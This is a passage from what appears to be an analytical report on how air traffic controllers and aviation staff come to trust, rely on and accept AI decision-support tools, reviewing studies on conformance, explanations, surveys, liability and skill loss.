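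Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, argue that developers should keep updates compatible with what users have learned to expect. One method is to penalise the new version during training for mistakes on cases the old version got right. However, the more compatible an update has to be, the less accurate it becomes. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes to reduce this loss of accuracy by increasing the penalty on the kinds of case a particular user usually meets. In air traffic control, this might mean a heavier penalty for new mistakes on each sector's typical traffic, although a centre would then have to test and maintain a different version for each sector.

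Users may not notice when an update changes a tool. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and another study in which simply telling people about an update helped repair their trust after failures. But such a notice doesn't necessarily show controllers where to trust the tool. Controllers who are told only that version 4.2 is now running know that some of the old tips may be wrong, but not which ones.

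Controllers also have little time to learn how each new version of a tool fails. If a version gave one wrong alert in 100 shifts, a controller learning only from their own shifts would wait perhaps half a year to see one. A tool updated every three months would usually change again before that happened. A watch that shares its experiences could learn much faster, but only about failures its members notice.

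### What this means for formal training

Procter and Rouncefield want training to cover an agent's strengths and weaknesses, its methods, its limits and the criteria for judging its performance. Besides training, they want displays that help controllers judge an agent's behaviour as it happens, and they want the organisation to monitor the agent continuously and learn from what it finds. They distinguish agents that recommend clearances to a controller from agents that control a sector under supervision. For people supervising the second kind, they suggest rotating roles and continued hands-on controlling to prevent loss of skill. They consider informal sharing within the watch as important as formal courses.

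A centre could collect the tips that its watches already use and turn the best ones into simulator failures of the kind described earlier, so that trainees experience traps they would otherwise only hear about. The centre should first check each tip against recorded traffic, as Wickens and colleagues did with alerts, because some will be wrong and others will describe a version of the tool no longer in use. Comparing lists between watches would also show which traps only some staff know about.

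Updates require shorter, more frequent training. Before a new version goes into service, a centre could run the old and new versions on the same recorded situations, one recommendation at a time, and have instructors grade the cases where the two differ. Controllers would then practise on those cases. In the example above, these would include at least 28 routine cases that the new version gets wrong for the first time and at least 58 bad-weather cases that it now gets right. Controllers need to practise on both kinds so that they learn new checks and drop those that no longer find errors.

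No one seems to have tried this, but much of the equipment exists. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), qualified controllers can already observe, question, interrupt and replay agents in Bluebird's simulations. A whole watch could do the exercise together, so its members could compare notes before the new version is used on live traffic.

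## What makes controllers accept or refuse a tool

A controller can know exactly where a tool is reliable and still not want it. For example, a centre might spend a year trying out a tool that recommends clearances. One of its controllers correctly believes the tool is right 97% of the time, follows its good advice and catches most of its bad advice, but says no when the centre asks staff whether to keep it.

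A controller can trust a tool as much as its accuracy warrants and rely on it appropriately, yet still not accept it. Training in trust or reliance would then have little to correct. She may dislike spending her shifts approving solutions she didn't devise, or expect to be slower at taking over from the tool once she has had less practice. A lecture on the tool's accuracy wouldn't address these objections, because she already knows how accurate it is. She could also be right, since the accuracy figure doesn't account for lost practice.

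In the questionnaire study *User experiences and expectations towards automation and safety in air traffic control*, controllers stressed that they did not want to become the backup for the automation. They expected automation and workload to increase, and safety and their awareness of the traffic situation to decrease. These effects were expected rather than measured, but a controller who expects them has a reason to oppose even an accurate tool.

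One controller may dislike a tool but still check its advice, while a colleague welcomes it because it makes his shifts easier and has stopped checking it. A centre that surveyed only acceptance would count him as a success and her as a problem. If the tool is compulsory, usage logs would not show the difference either, because both have to use it.

### The technology acceptance model

The best-known theory of acceptance is the technology acceptance model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis published in 1989. In this model, people intend to use a technology if they believe it will improve their performance at work (perceived usefulness) and take little effort to use (perceived ease of use). Ease of use also makes a tool seem more useful, because people can put the effort they save into their work.

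The model fits optional office software, but it fits compulsory safety tools less well. Controllers can't opt out of a conflict alert, so their intentions are a poor guide to whether they will use it. The model also covers a tool's effect on the user's own performance, but not who is responsible for its mistakes or whether the job that remains is worth doing. A safety net may be worth having even if a careful controller finds it useless on 999 shifts out of 1,000.

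A design that people want to use can also be less safe, as Buçinca's experiment with forcing functions suggested.

### The point at which willingness drops

In his University of New South Wales doctoral thesis, *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, Bekier looked for the "tipping point" between no automation and full automation at which controllers start to resist. In his first study, published with two colleagues in 2012, controllers answered an online survey about two invented decision-making tools. They were less willing to accept a tool once it took the decision away from them. On EASA's scale, this point would fall roughly between Level 2A, where the person keeps full authority, and Level 2B, where the person has only part of it.

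Trust and job satisfaction, which earlier research had treated as the main predictors of acceptance, explained only 4% to 7% of the differences in controllers' willingness to accept more automation (a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.26). Because trust was such a weak predictor, it is less surprising that a controller might trust a tool and still oppose it. The method may account for part of this weakness, since controllers were predicting their reactions to tools that did not exist, and any imprecision in the questionnaire would have lowered the correlation.

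Bekier later repeated the test with people who were not controllers and found the same tipping point. These participants had no licence or sector to protect, so professional conservatism can't be the whole explanation. People may object to answering for decisions they did not make, although the two groups could also have reached the same tipping point for different reasons.

*Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure* (2017) found that participants were less willing to accept high levels of automation after using it than before. Forty people learned to use a computer-based air traffic control program, then did one exercise with automation and one without, in varying order. The result contradicts the expectation that resistance fades once people have tried automation. The chief executive of the company behind SMART made a similar argument when he put much of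 the skepticism down to "not knowing".

This was a single exercise with one system, and participants may have learned that the system really was awkward or dull to supervise. The result doesn't show that a good tool would lose support in the same way. By one colleague's account, UK controllers gained confidence in conflict alert, but they had much longer to get used to it, and it leaves the decision with them. A centre that plans to win staff over with a demonstration should still consider that it might put them off.

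### What controllers say they want

In *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011) looked for factors in acceptance that trust and job satisfaction did not explain. They interviewed 20 controllers from one central European provider, who had worked in the job for 15 years on average, for about half an hour each. The researchers sorted the words controllers used about their tools into three categories: user-friendliness (the design of the interface), functionality (whether the tool suited its purpose) and quality (matters such as accuracy, robustness and false alarms).

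| Question | User-friendliness | Functionality | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best features of current tools (43 answers) | 37.2% | 58.1% | 4.7% |
| Worst features of current tools (31 answers) | 45.1% | 35.5% | 19.4% |
| Features they would insist on in a new tool (51 answers) | 52.9% | 21.5% | 25.5% |

Bekier and colleagues infer from the low figures for quality that controllers almost take stability, reliability and accuracy for granted. If so, the ranking may not apply to machine-learning tools, whose accuracy nobody can take for granted yet.

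Bekier's thesis describes the three qualities as important predictors of acceptance, but the interviews cannot support that claim. They recorded what controllers praised and complained about, but did not measure how willing each controller was to accept a tool. When Bekier then tested the qualities as predictors, they helped very little. The people in that test were not controllers, so the qualities could still matter more to professionals.

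Radar work, including finding and solving conflicts, made up 38.5% of controllers' answers about what motivated them most. Their most common complaint, with 37.5% of answers, was having no traffic. They wanted automation to remove boring and standardised tasks so that they could concentrate on conflicts. A tool that recommends solutions to conflicts does roughly the reverse. It takes over the part of the job they enjoy and leaves them to monitor. Bekier and colleagues suggest first automating tasks such as managing flight data and handing aircraft over to the next sector.

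All 20 controllers also said that automation could not do their core tasks better than a person, though the researchers concede that this question was leading. The percentages in the table are based on the number of answers, so talkative interviewees influenced them more.

### Judging their own solutions in disguise

Controllers may also refuse a tool because it solves problems differently from how they would. A program might always choose the shortest route, while the controller prefers to send one aircraft behind the other and no longer have to think about either. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) uses its title phrase for the match between how a tool appears to solve a problem and how the operator would solve it.

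Earlier projects tried to build tools that reason like controllers, but they could never guarantee a match. Westin, working with Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn, avoided this problem by using no algorithm. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand in short simulated scenes. The researchers rotated each of four scenes to four angles and renamed the points on the map, so that each controller solved each conflict four times without noticing.

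Later in the same four-week period, the controllers saw the scenes again with what they believed was automated advice. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest was a colleague's solution that also worked but differed in the aircraft chosen, the type of instruction or its direction. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion, and then rated how much they agreed with it. They reported not recognising any of the replays.

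| Measure | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average rating | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant. Matching the controller's own solution raised the acceptance rate by about 18 percentage points, but controllers also accepted more than half of the solutions they would not have chosen.

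Westin calls the first measure acceptance, although following a single piece of advice is closer to reliance. A controller could accept every recommendation and still not want the tool. The experiment also did not test whether controllers can recognise bad advice. Westin had told them that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, so accepting it was never dangerous and controllers could reject it simply because they preferred another solution.

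The amount of traffic mattered almost as much as the match. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy scenes and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suspects that they did not fully evaluate the advice when they were short of time. A high acceptance rate can therefore be a sign of overload, and a rise during the summer peak does not necessarily mean that staff have come to like the tool.

The setting was also simpler than a real sector. Traffic ran at four times normal speed, all aircraft stayed at one height, and the controllers had an average of 2.5 years' experience. The thesis reports 512 pieces of advice, or 32 per controller, but its description of the procedure includes only 16 scenes with advice per controller.

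### Why they refused a quarter of their own solutions

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, or 25%. (TU Delft's project page *MUFASA 2* gives 61, or 23.8%.) They might have been biased against machines or against advice from anyone, or they might have changed their minds about how to solve the conflict.

Westin tested the first possibility with five experienced controllers, who received advice labelled as coming either from the automation or from another controller. In a questionnaire, they said they preferred the human adviser. The label made no clear difference to which advice they accepted, but five people are too few to rule out a bias.

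The third possibility has better support. Westin compared the solutions that controllers had produced by hand when the same conflict came up four times. They were consistent in their general approach, such as whether to turn an aircraft in front of or behind the other and whether to move one aircraft or both, but not in details such as the direction and angle of a turn. So a replay could follow a controller's usual approach and still look wrong, for instance because it turned the aircraft by 20 degrees when the controller now had 10 in mind.

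If controllers reject a quarter of their own solutions, even a tool that imitated them perfectly would probably not have reached much more than 75% acceptance in this experiment. A centre whose staff reject 30% of a new tool's advice therefore cannot conclude from that figure alone that they are resisting the tool.

*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), a review of 16 papers, adds that more experienced controllers seem to be more consistent. Some of those papers found that controllers mostly change headings and others that they mostly change altitude, perhaps because airspace and local rules differ. Westin's controllers couldn't change altitude, so some of the solutions he recorded as their own may have been second choices.

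A controller's style may also depend on the display. In another of Westin's experiments, nine trainees used a more informative version of the diagram of safe headings and speeds. They understood it better and began to solve more conflicts by changing speed. A tool that had learned their habits on the old display would no longer have matched the way they worked.

### A tool that learns the controller's style

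The EU-funded MAHALO project replaced the disguised replays with advice from actual models. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes its experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyses data from 32 of them. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that handled routine traffic and advised them on two conflicts, each repeated so that they saw it nine times.

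The advice came in three kinds. Personal advice was based on the controller's own habits, and group advice on the habits of all the controllers together. Optimised advice used neither and came from a model designed to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

Personal advice did not do best in every conflict, so conformance does not always help. In one of the two Italian conflicts, controllers agreed most with the optimised advice. In the other, agreement did not differ overall between the three kinds of advice. The Swedish controllers preferred personal and optimised advice to group advice in one conflict, and personal and group advice to optimised advice in the other.

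The results were similar for how much controllers altered the advice before using it. The table shows the average change they made to the planned passing distance between the two aircraft, in nautical miles, for the same conflict in both countries.

| Country | Personal advice | Group advice | Optimised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Sweden | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |

The optimised model differed between the two countries. In Italy it advised early, with turns of about 15 degrees that left the aircraft six to eight miles apart. In Sweden it advised later than most controllers would have and left more than ten miles between aircraft, over twice the legal minimum.

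The personal advice was also only loosely tailored to each controller. The researchers had too little data to train a stable model for each one, so they built the advice from patterns in each controller's six solutions to the same conflict, which most controllers had varied. In the Italian conflict where controllers preferred the optimised advice, they also rated it as more similar to their own solution than the personal advice was. This can be read as support for conformance, since they preferred the advice they thought resembled their own. But they gave both ratings in the same pause, and someone who likes a solution may well say they would have done the same.

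Westin and colleagues think the passing distance explains much of the pattern. They divided controllers into two groups by how close their usual distance was to the optimised model's target. The closer group generally responded better to the optimised advice. For example, in one Italian conflict with the most detailed display, the typical controller in the closer group left the advised distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 miles.

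The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Seven measures, four combinations of country and conflict, and three levels of detail on the display allow 84 comparisons between the groups. Eleven were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about four, and one of the eleven was in the opposite direction. Each group had only seven to nine people.

The displays differed in how much they showed about the advice. The simplest showed a line for the new heading, the next added the diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the third added text giving the reasons and the intended passing distance. More detail had no overall effect on how controllers responded, though the trend was negative. Westin and colleagues explain that controllers have a clearer reason to change the advice if they can see that it is based on a passing distance of ten miles when they would have chosen seven.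 They argue that a display should help controllers judge whether advice suits the situation, which will sometimes mean accepting less of it.

*Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, the European Commission's CORDIS summary of the project, makes the results look neater than they were. It reports that controllers were more open to systems that matched their preferred solutions and did not add to their workload, but were reluctant to base decisions on the system's output without inspecting it first. A centre should want that reluctance from people who answer for the result, even though a project that wanted only acceptance might see it as an obstacle.

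### Explanations that controllers tried

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested explanations on 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training at the French civil aviation school. The algorithm they used searches for flight paths much as Falcon does, and it proposed a solution to a conflict. One display showed only the proposed paths and instructions. The other added a heat map of the paths the algorithm had explored, with green for changes that would keep aircraft more than seven miles apart and red for those that would not. Controllers could see from the map why the algorithm had turned one aircraft and left another alone.

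Participants were more willing to use the tool with the heat map (p = 0.048), and recordings of their brain activity suggested a lower mental workload (p = 0.034). Both effects were small. The heat map accounted for about 7% of the variation in willingness, while the difference between experts and students accounted for about 25%, with students more willing. The heat map made no significant difference to whether participants thought the tool would improve their work, a belief close to what Davis means by usefulness.

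In the interviews, however, the experts ultimately favoured the plain version and worried that the heat map would clutter the display and hide important information. They were also reluctant to accept AI solutions at all because they feared losing time and control. They noted that the algorithm did not fully capture strategies such as sharing delays among several flights. Controllers may like an explanation in a trial and still not want it on the radar screen, but with only 11 experts, the study can't show whether the questionnaires or the interviews are the better guide.

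Some participants, especially students, began to doubt their own solutions when the AI proposed something different, but the experiment didn't measure whether their doubt was justified. A student who is easily persuaded may report more willingness to use a tool and also be worse at resisting its errors, so the students' greater enthusiasm isn't necessarily a good sign.

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) note that controllers in earlier tests had preferred displays without explanations, and ask when controllers would want one. Eight licensed controllers from four countries imagined that an AI had detected a conflict in a busy sector and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. The researchers then took them through 11 situations.

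| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation (of 8) |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| The AI treats two similar conflicts differently | 6 |
| Learning new strategies from the AI | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the AI | 4 |
| Doubting the AI because it is new | 3, two of them only on request |
| Agreeing with the AI | 1, only on request |

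Controllers agreed most about wanting explanations for paperwork and for their supervisors. Yet they tended to rank these two the least important of the 11 situations and the safety of the advice the most important, although the differences were not statistically significant. They seem to want explanations partly to protect themselves if someone later questions a decision.

Five of the eight saw no need for an explanation when they doubted a new tool. One said that distrust would make them skeptical of the explanation too. If that is common, explanations will be least persuasive to the people developers most want to convince, and tools will first need a record of good performance.

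Controllers understandably don't want reasons for advice they already agree with, since reading them takes time. But a controller and a tool can agree because they share a wrong assumption. Showing the tool's assumption briefly on the screen (such as "levels at 34,000 feet") would take less attention than an explanation and might help controllers catch that kind of error.

Eight people answered questions about an imaginary tool, so the exact counts mean little. The researchers did not test whether explanations changed any decisions.

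### Whether a tool should agree with its user

A tool that learns to match its user's decisions may no longer improve them. The hypothetical controller in the section on trust could go from 850 correct decisions to 938 with a tool whose advice sometimes differed from her own judgment. If the tool copied her perfectly, she would accept all of its advice and still be right 850 times, so developers who judged the two tools by acceptance would choose the one that didn't help her.

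Westin counts controllers' faster responses to their own solutions as a benefit, but they may respond faster because they check familiar advice less. None of these experiments tested whether controllers catch wrong advice less often when it is in their own style than when it is in an unfamiliar one. Westin also warns that personalised systems can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform.

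A controller who would solve a conflict differently from the tool isn't necessarily making a mistake, because many conflicts have several safe solutions and controllers disagree about which to use. A tool could first discard every solution that fails a safety check, then recommend the remaining one closest to the controller's habits. Personalising the choice this way might make the solutions somewhat less efficient, but it wouldn't make the tool copy the controller's mistakes.

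Westin and colleagues propose a version of this in which the system still looks for the best solution, but the controller can adjust certain settings. They consider passing distance the most promising setting to adjust. Letting controllers choose it may lengthen flights only slightly. Suppose an aircraft turns away 50 nautical miles before the point where it would meet an oncoming aircraft, then turns back. Passing at seven miles adds about 1.0 mile to its route, and passing at 10.5 miles adds about 2.2, a difference of about nine seconds at 480 knots. The wider margin could be more of a problem in a crowded sector, because it takes up space that other flights need.

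When the tool's solution is clearly better than the one the controller would choose, conformance is the wrong goal. Westin and colleagues suggest that the system should then explain why its solution is better. Several of Fennedy's controllers wanted this kind of explanation, and they might well read it, because it would appear only when the tool's solution differed from their own.

Westin also suggests that conformance may help most in getting controllers to accept a new tool. Making the tool less conformal later would be risky, though. Controllers would have learned to trust a tool that solved conflicts their way, and the change would surprise them as any other update would. They would also have reason to feel tricked unless the centre had told them from the start that the tool would change.

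Personal styles can cause trouble between colleagues too. One of Fennedy's controllers saw no room for creativity in live operations, because unusual solutions make a controller unpredictable to the team. If each controller's tool had its own style, personal habits could become more fixed, and the person taking over a sector might inherit traffic arranged in an unfamiliar way. A setting with a limited range, visible to the whole watch, would avoid most of this. It would also leave the controller a real decision, which may matter more to someone at the tipping point than whether the advice looks familiar.

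## Organisational reasons for resisting AI tools in aviation

Controllers and pilots can refuse a tool for reasons that have little to do with its advice. They may doubt that their employer will stand by them after an accident, or expect to lose skills or colleagues once the tool arrives. A manager who puts such resistance down to ignorance will probably order a course, on reasoning like this:

1. Staff resist the tool because they don't understand it.
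2. Training gives them that understanding.
3. Staff who understand the tool accept it.
4. So training removes the resistance.

The chief executive of the company behind SMART made part of this argument when he attributed much of the skepticism to "not knowing". Each step of the argument is true of some people, but training can remove resistance only among those for whom every step is true.

### Professionals who know about AI and still refuse it

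*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey that asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. The survey ran for three weeks, closed in January 2024 and drew 231 valid responses. Respondents had to work with AI systems or be affected by them at work, and EASA recruited them through its AI community and online. About 80% worked in industry and 17% for national regulators. Most had more than ten years' experience, and 76% said they worked directly with AI. They rated their own understanding of AI in aviation at 3.52 out of 5.

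For each scenario, respondents rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. The table gives the average of the three ratings.

| What the AI does in the scenario | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Allocates airport terminals to airlines | 4.88 |
| Controls traffic in a team with a human planner | 4.71 |
| Assigns airline crew to flights, using personal data | 4.56 |
| Takes over and aborts a landing | 4.46 |
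| Recognises speech, better for some voices than others | 4.43 |
| Assists with aircraft maintenance | 4.36 |
| Monitors the body signals of a pilot flying alone | 4.18 |
| Has kept aircraft apart for years, then fails in a cyberattack | 3.62 |

The overall average was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, with acceptance at 4.34, trust at 4.28 and comfort at 4.58. EASA (2025) called the overall average the acceptance rating when it announced the results. Berlenga treats 3.5 as the middle of the scale, but the middle is 4, so the average answer was barely positive.

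Of the 231 respondents, 171 rejected at least one of the eight scenarios. EASA describes this as two-thirds, although it is 74%. The result doesn't mean that most respondents would refuse a particular tool. If each had a 15% chance of rejecting any one scenario, and each decision were independent, about 73% would reject at least one. Only 20% rejected working in a team with an AI controller.

EASA asked everyone who rejected a scenario what would change their mind and what other ethical concerns they had, then sorted the answers into 2,395 items. About 30% concerned the AI system itself, such as its performance and the conditions it was meant for. Another 28% concerned harm to the people using it, 11% the use of their data and 6% aviation safety. These are shares of comments, so people who wrote more counted for more. The 156 items about the AI controller came from at most about 40 people.

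Those 156 items give a rough idea of how much training could do. Training accounted for 18, gaining experience with the system for 12 and transparency for 10, about a quarter in total. Human oversight came up 24 times, and clarity about who is responsible for what 18 times. No more than eight items were outright rejections of AI. Most people named conditions instead, many of which were not about knowledge.

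The lowest-rated scenario is set in 2035, when controllers step in about once a year and practise in a simulator every three months. EASA asked respondents how they felt about their readiness to take over after a cyberattack, so a low rating reflects doubt about their own skills and does not measure whether they would accept the AI. Some of that doubt may be justified, because the published profile of respondents does not separate controllers from engineers or regulators, and an engineer has no reason to feel ready to control traffic.

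A survey about imaginary tools can show which worries come to mind, but it can't predict whether people would refuse a real tool they had seen working. Respondents also rated their own knowledge and chose to take part. Still, ignorance is unlikely to be the main reason that people who mostly work with AI object.

### Controllers who knew little about AI and accepted a tool

Pybus (2022), in *The Influence Automation is having on Air Traffic Control*, interviewed 14 approach controllers about Time Based Separation, a tool NATS introduced at Heathrow to space aircraft on final approach. Controllers used to keep each aircraft a fixed distance behind the one ahead so that it stayed clear of the turbulent wake. An aircraft flying at 140 knots covers four nautical miles in 103 seconds in still air but needs 144 seconds against a 40-knot headwind, so fixed distances reduced the number of landings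 on windy days. The new tool bases the spacing on time instead, and a marker on the radar display shows how close the next aircraft can safely be.

One controller recalled that strong headwinds used to cut Heathrow's landing rate to 32 an hour, and said the airport now landed 39 or 40. The spacing tool calculates the gaps between aircraft from the wind and does not need machine learning, so it is better evidence about introducing tools in general than about AI.

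When Pybus asked the controllers what they knew about AI, most mentioned little beyond films, the news and devices such as Alexa. Only one, who had worked on neural networks as a student in the 1990s, knew much more. They were also wary of what technology might do to their job. Asked to pick cards describing their feelings about it, they chose 30 with words such as "cautious" and "apprehensive" and 15 with words such as "relaxed" and "comfortable". Yet Pybus found no resistance to Time Based Separation.

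Pybus attributes this largely to how NATS introduced the tool. Controllers sat on a core team that passed their colleagues' requests to the developers. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK safety regulator, approved the tool. Controllers still directed the aircraft themselves, using the marker as guidance, and could see the landing rate improve.

Pybus was not neutral, because he was a manager at NATS, which sponsored his thesis. He acknowledges that controllers may have kept resistant views to themselves. The 14 controllers he interviewed all worked in one unit, and he spoke to them after the tool had succeeded. But they told him about their colleagues' suspicions of management, so they were not just being polite.

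### What a course can't explain

Training can teach staff only what the organisation knows or has decided. *An Organizational Study into the Concept of Automation* (Amaldi and Smoker, 2013) describes a review that NATS began in late 2011 of its approach to automation. Smoker worked at NATS. NATS officials first listed 14 problems. About 70 people from NATS and other industries discussed them at a workshop in April 2012, and about 25 ranked them in July.

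The officials said that NATS had no agreed vision for automation and no clear understanding of how automation would affect operational staff's responsibility for decisions. Project teams were already planning around unstated assumptions about what people and machines would each do. The officials also thought NATS was probably wrong to assume that controllers could return to manual working after a period of automation.

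An instructor at the time could hardly have given a controller a reliable answer about who would be accountable for an automated decision. Officials and specialists raised these worries, so ignorance among front-line staff doesn't explain them.

In April the most popular proposal, with 15 votes, was to define the controller's future role. Two proposals about training received 21 votes between them, so participants also thought training mattered, but instructors can't explain the new role until it has been defined. In July the participants judged that only the lack of an agreed vision needed immediate attention.

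### Whether understanding brings acceptance

Amaldi and Smoker cite research on cockpit warnings of an imminent collision, which pilots do not always obey unless they can check that the advice fits the rest of the situation. They add that people comply more readily when they understand the criteria behind the advice. But this evidence is about reliance on particular warnings, and a pilot who follows every warning may still object to a system that takes over the controls.

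Explaining a tool also clears up plain misunderstandings. According to KUNR, Don Beyer, a congressman whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, called SMART "a system that holds Americans' lives in its hands". SMART is a planning tool, so this exaggerates its role. Graham (2026) reported on 2 October in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a "good conversation" with the head of the FAA had eased some of Beyer's worries.

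Eleven days later Beyer joined more than two dozen lawmakers who asked the FAA to pause the tool around Washington. In their letter, which CNA's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* quotes, they said they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports and knew of no efforts to train safety staff to use SMART. Lawmakers are not operators, but their response is a useful comparison. The conversation had corrected a misunderstanding, but the lawmakers still wanted evidence, which another conversation could not have provided.

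Understanding may even reduce acceptance. In the 2017 experiment described earlier, people were less willing to accept high levels of automation after trying it. Several of the Heathrow controllers were relaxed about AI because they expected to retire before it could do their job, and one pointed to how slowly NATS introduces new projects. A course that convinced them the technology was improving quickly could well have made them less relaxed.

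### Who answers for following or refusing advice

Unclear liability can make people resist a tool they believe is accurate. Once a tool gives advice, there is a record of what it recommended. After an incident, an investigator can ask why a controller followed bad advice without checking it or ignored good advice. Without the tool, controllers answer only for their own judgment, so keeping it out of the control room spares them both questions.

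One of EASA's respondents wrote, "I would fear that any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine". EASA also asked who should be responsible if an AI controller failed and two aircraft came too close. Only 13% chose the human planner working beside it, and 34% chose the air traffic provider. When EASA asked who should be accountable, 6% chose the planner and 39% the provider. But employers, regulators and courts decide who is held responsible, and staff can't know in advance whether they will agree with the respondents. One Heathrow controller asked Pybus whether the engineers, the software developers or the controller would be liable.

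One controller using Time Based Separation said that if the marker was wrong, "it's NATS' problem, not mine", because NATS had designed the system and trained them to follow it. Holding NATS responsible probably made the tool easier to accept, but it may also have made controllers less careful. The same controller said that they didn't think about trust. Another warned of "slavishly sticking to" the marker and losing awareness of how much wake each aircraft produces. In Skitka's flight experiment, the students who felt most relieved of responsibility tended to follow more wrong instructions.

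A centre therefore needs a rule that protects staff without excusing them from checking. It could promise not to punish controllers who make a reasonable check, whether they then follow an approved tool's advice or reject it. Before the tool arrives, controllers would need to know what counts as a reasonable check in the time available.

### Losing skills, and losing colleagues

Procter and Rouncefield point out that UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their validation, the approval to work a particular sector. The rule makes sense only if skill fades without practice, so controllers who fear losing skill to automation share an assumption with their regulators.

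If an AI agent ran the sector while the controller watched, someone would have to decide whether watching counted towards the 14 hours. If it did, a controller could keep a validation for years while controlling almost no aircraft. If it didn't, the centre would have to schedule regular manual work and give up some of the benefit it bought the tool for.

Of the 272 items from EASA's respondents about the cyberattack scenario, 103 concerned professional competence, most often the need for regular manual practice. Another 60 concerned training, mainly recurrent training, on-the-job training and practice for failures. These respondents wanted training in doing the work without the tool, which a course on how the AI works would not have provided.

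The Heathrow controllers disagreed about whether the marker had reduced their skill. Some thought it had, because they no longer needed to remember the distances between different types of aircraft. Others said that placing an aircraft precisely on a marker took more skill than judging a gap. One wondered how trainees who had always had the marker would manage without it. Pybus did not measure anyone's manual skill, so it is unclear who was right. Doctors became worse at detecting bowel growths unaided after they started using AI, which suggests that the worry about losing skill is at least reasonable.

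AI tools can also threaten jobs, because a tool that lets each controller handle more traffic lets an employer hire fewer controllers. One of the Heathrow controllers said that a job spent monitoring might be less satisfying and pay less, with "a lot less of us required".

In the United States, layoffs seem unlikely any time soon. The FAA is thousands of certified controllers short of full staffing, and many controllers work mandatory overtime, according to WWNO. Tired controllers have good reason to welcome a tool that reduces their workload, but they may also suspect that their employer will use software as a substitute for hiring. Dave Riley, a retired FAA controller who generally supports SMART, doubts that it will do much to relieve the shortage.

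A published hiring plan would do more than training to reassure controllers who suspect that an AI tool will replace them. Training might even strengthen the suspicion, because demonstrating what the tool can do also shows how much of their work it could take over.

### Records that could be used against staff

Before Time Based Separation, nobody could easily see whether a Heathrow controller was leaving larger gaps between aircraft than necessary. The system's marker gave managers a baseline for comparison. One controller told Pybus that colleagues had feared managers would measure how far behind the marker each person kept aircraft, making it "a tool almost to punish the controller". NATS assured them that it would not use the data to judge performance. A controller who had helped with the project said that NATS had kept its word, and that staff trusted management enough for this not to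 be an issue.

The tool might have met much more opposition without that trust. In EASA's scenario about a pilot flying alone, the AI measures heart and brain activity and eye movements to judge the pilot's workload. Of those who answered, 44% distrusted the promise that their data would stay private, and 37% trusted it.

The same fear could affect the measures suggested earlier for improving reliance. A manager could also build a disciplinary case from a log of what controllers open before accepting advice, or of the plans they make before seeing it. If controllers suspect this, they may open windows they don't read or type in any plan at all, which would make the data useless for training. The centre should agree with staff beforehand who can see individual results, how long it will keep them and what it will never use them for.

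### Choosing a tool without its users

SMART and Time Based Separation were introduced to their users in very different ways. NATCA, the US controllers' union, had no part in SMART, although Nelson notes in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers* that the FAA may still have tested it. Reviewers can stop a bad recommendation, but that does not give controllers a say in how the tool works.

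Unlike a course, participation can give staff colleagues who have seen the tool's problems and know whether anyone fixed them. One Heathrow controller said he trusted the tool because he had spoken to the engineers several times a week during the project. In the United States, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had to deny on 13 November that SMART had caused a communications outage and a nationwide halt to departures. Controllers who had helped to test SMART could have judged that denial for themselves, without having to decide whether to believe Duffy.

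Trust in management also depends on managers being open about their motives. A Heathrow controller remarked that the airport always wants to land more aircraft and that nobody was "pretending it's any different". If NATS had presented the tool purely as a safety measure, a controller who noticed the extra landings could have wondered what else managers were hiding.

### Old equipment and slow approval

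Some delays that look like staff resistance have other causes. Higgins (2025), in *Air traffic control isn't the place for AI, aviation CEO says*, lists old machinery and outdated technology among the obstacles to AI in air traffic control, along with an industry resistant to change. Patrick Arnzen, who runs a flight-training company, told Higgins that companies can't deploy new technology without regulation that covers it. This is one executive's view, and regulation is not his only concern, since he also opposes handing control to AI.

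Old equipment can also make a good tool perform badly. For instance, software that doesn't receive a controller's instructions will produce many nuisance alerts. Staff who reject it for that reason understand it correctly, and the remedy is to connect it to better data.

Regulatory approval can delay a tool, but it also gives staff a reason to trust it. Several Heathrow controllers trusted Time Based Separation partly because the CAA had approved it. In EASA's survey, at least 80% of respondents wanted regulation in every scenario where EASA raised the question. An organisation that hurried a tool past the regulator would therefore remove one of the reasons staff are willing to use it.

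### The pilots' own case

Pilots' organisations have set out their own terms in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a December 2025 joint position paper from the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA).

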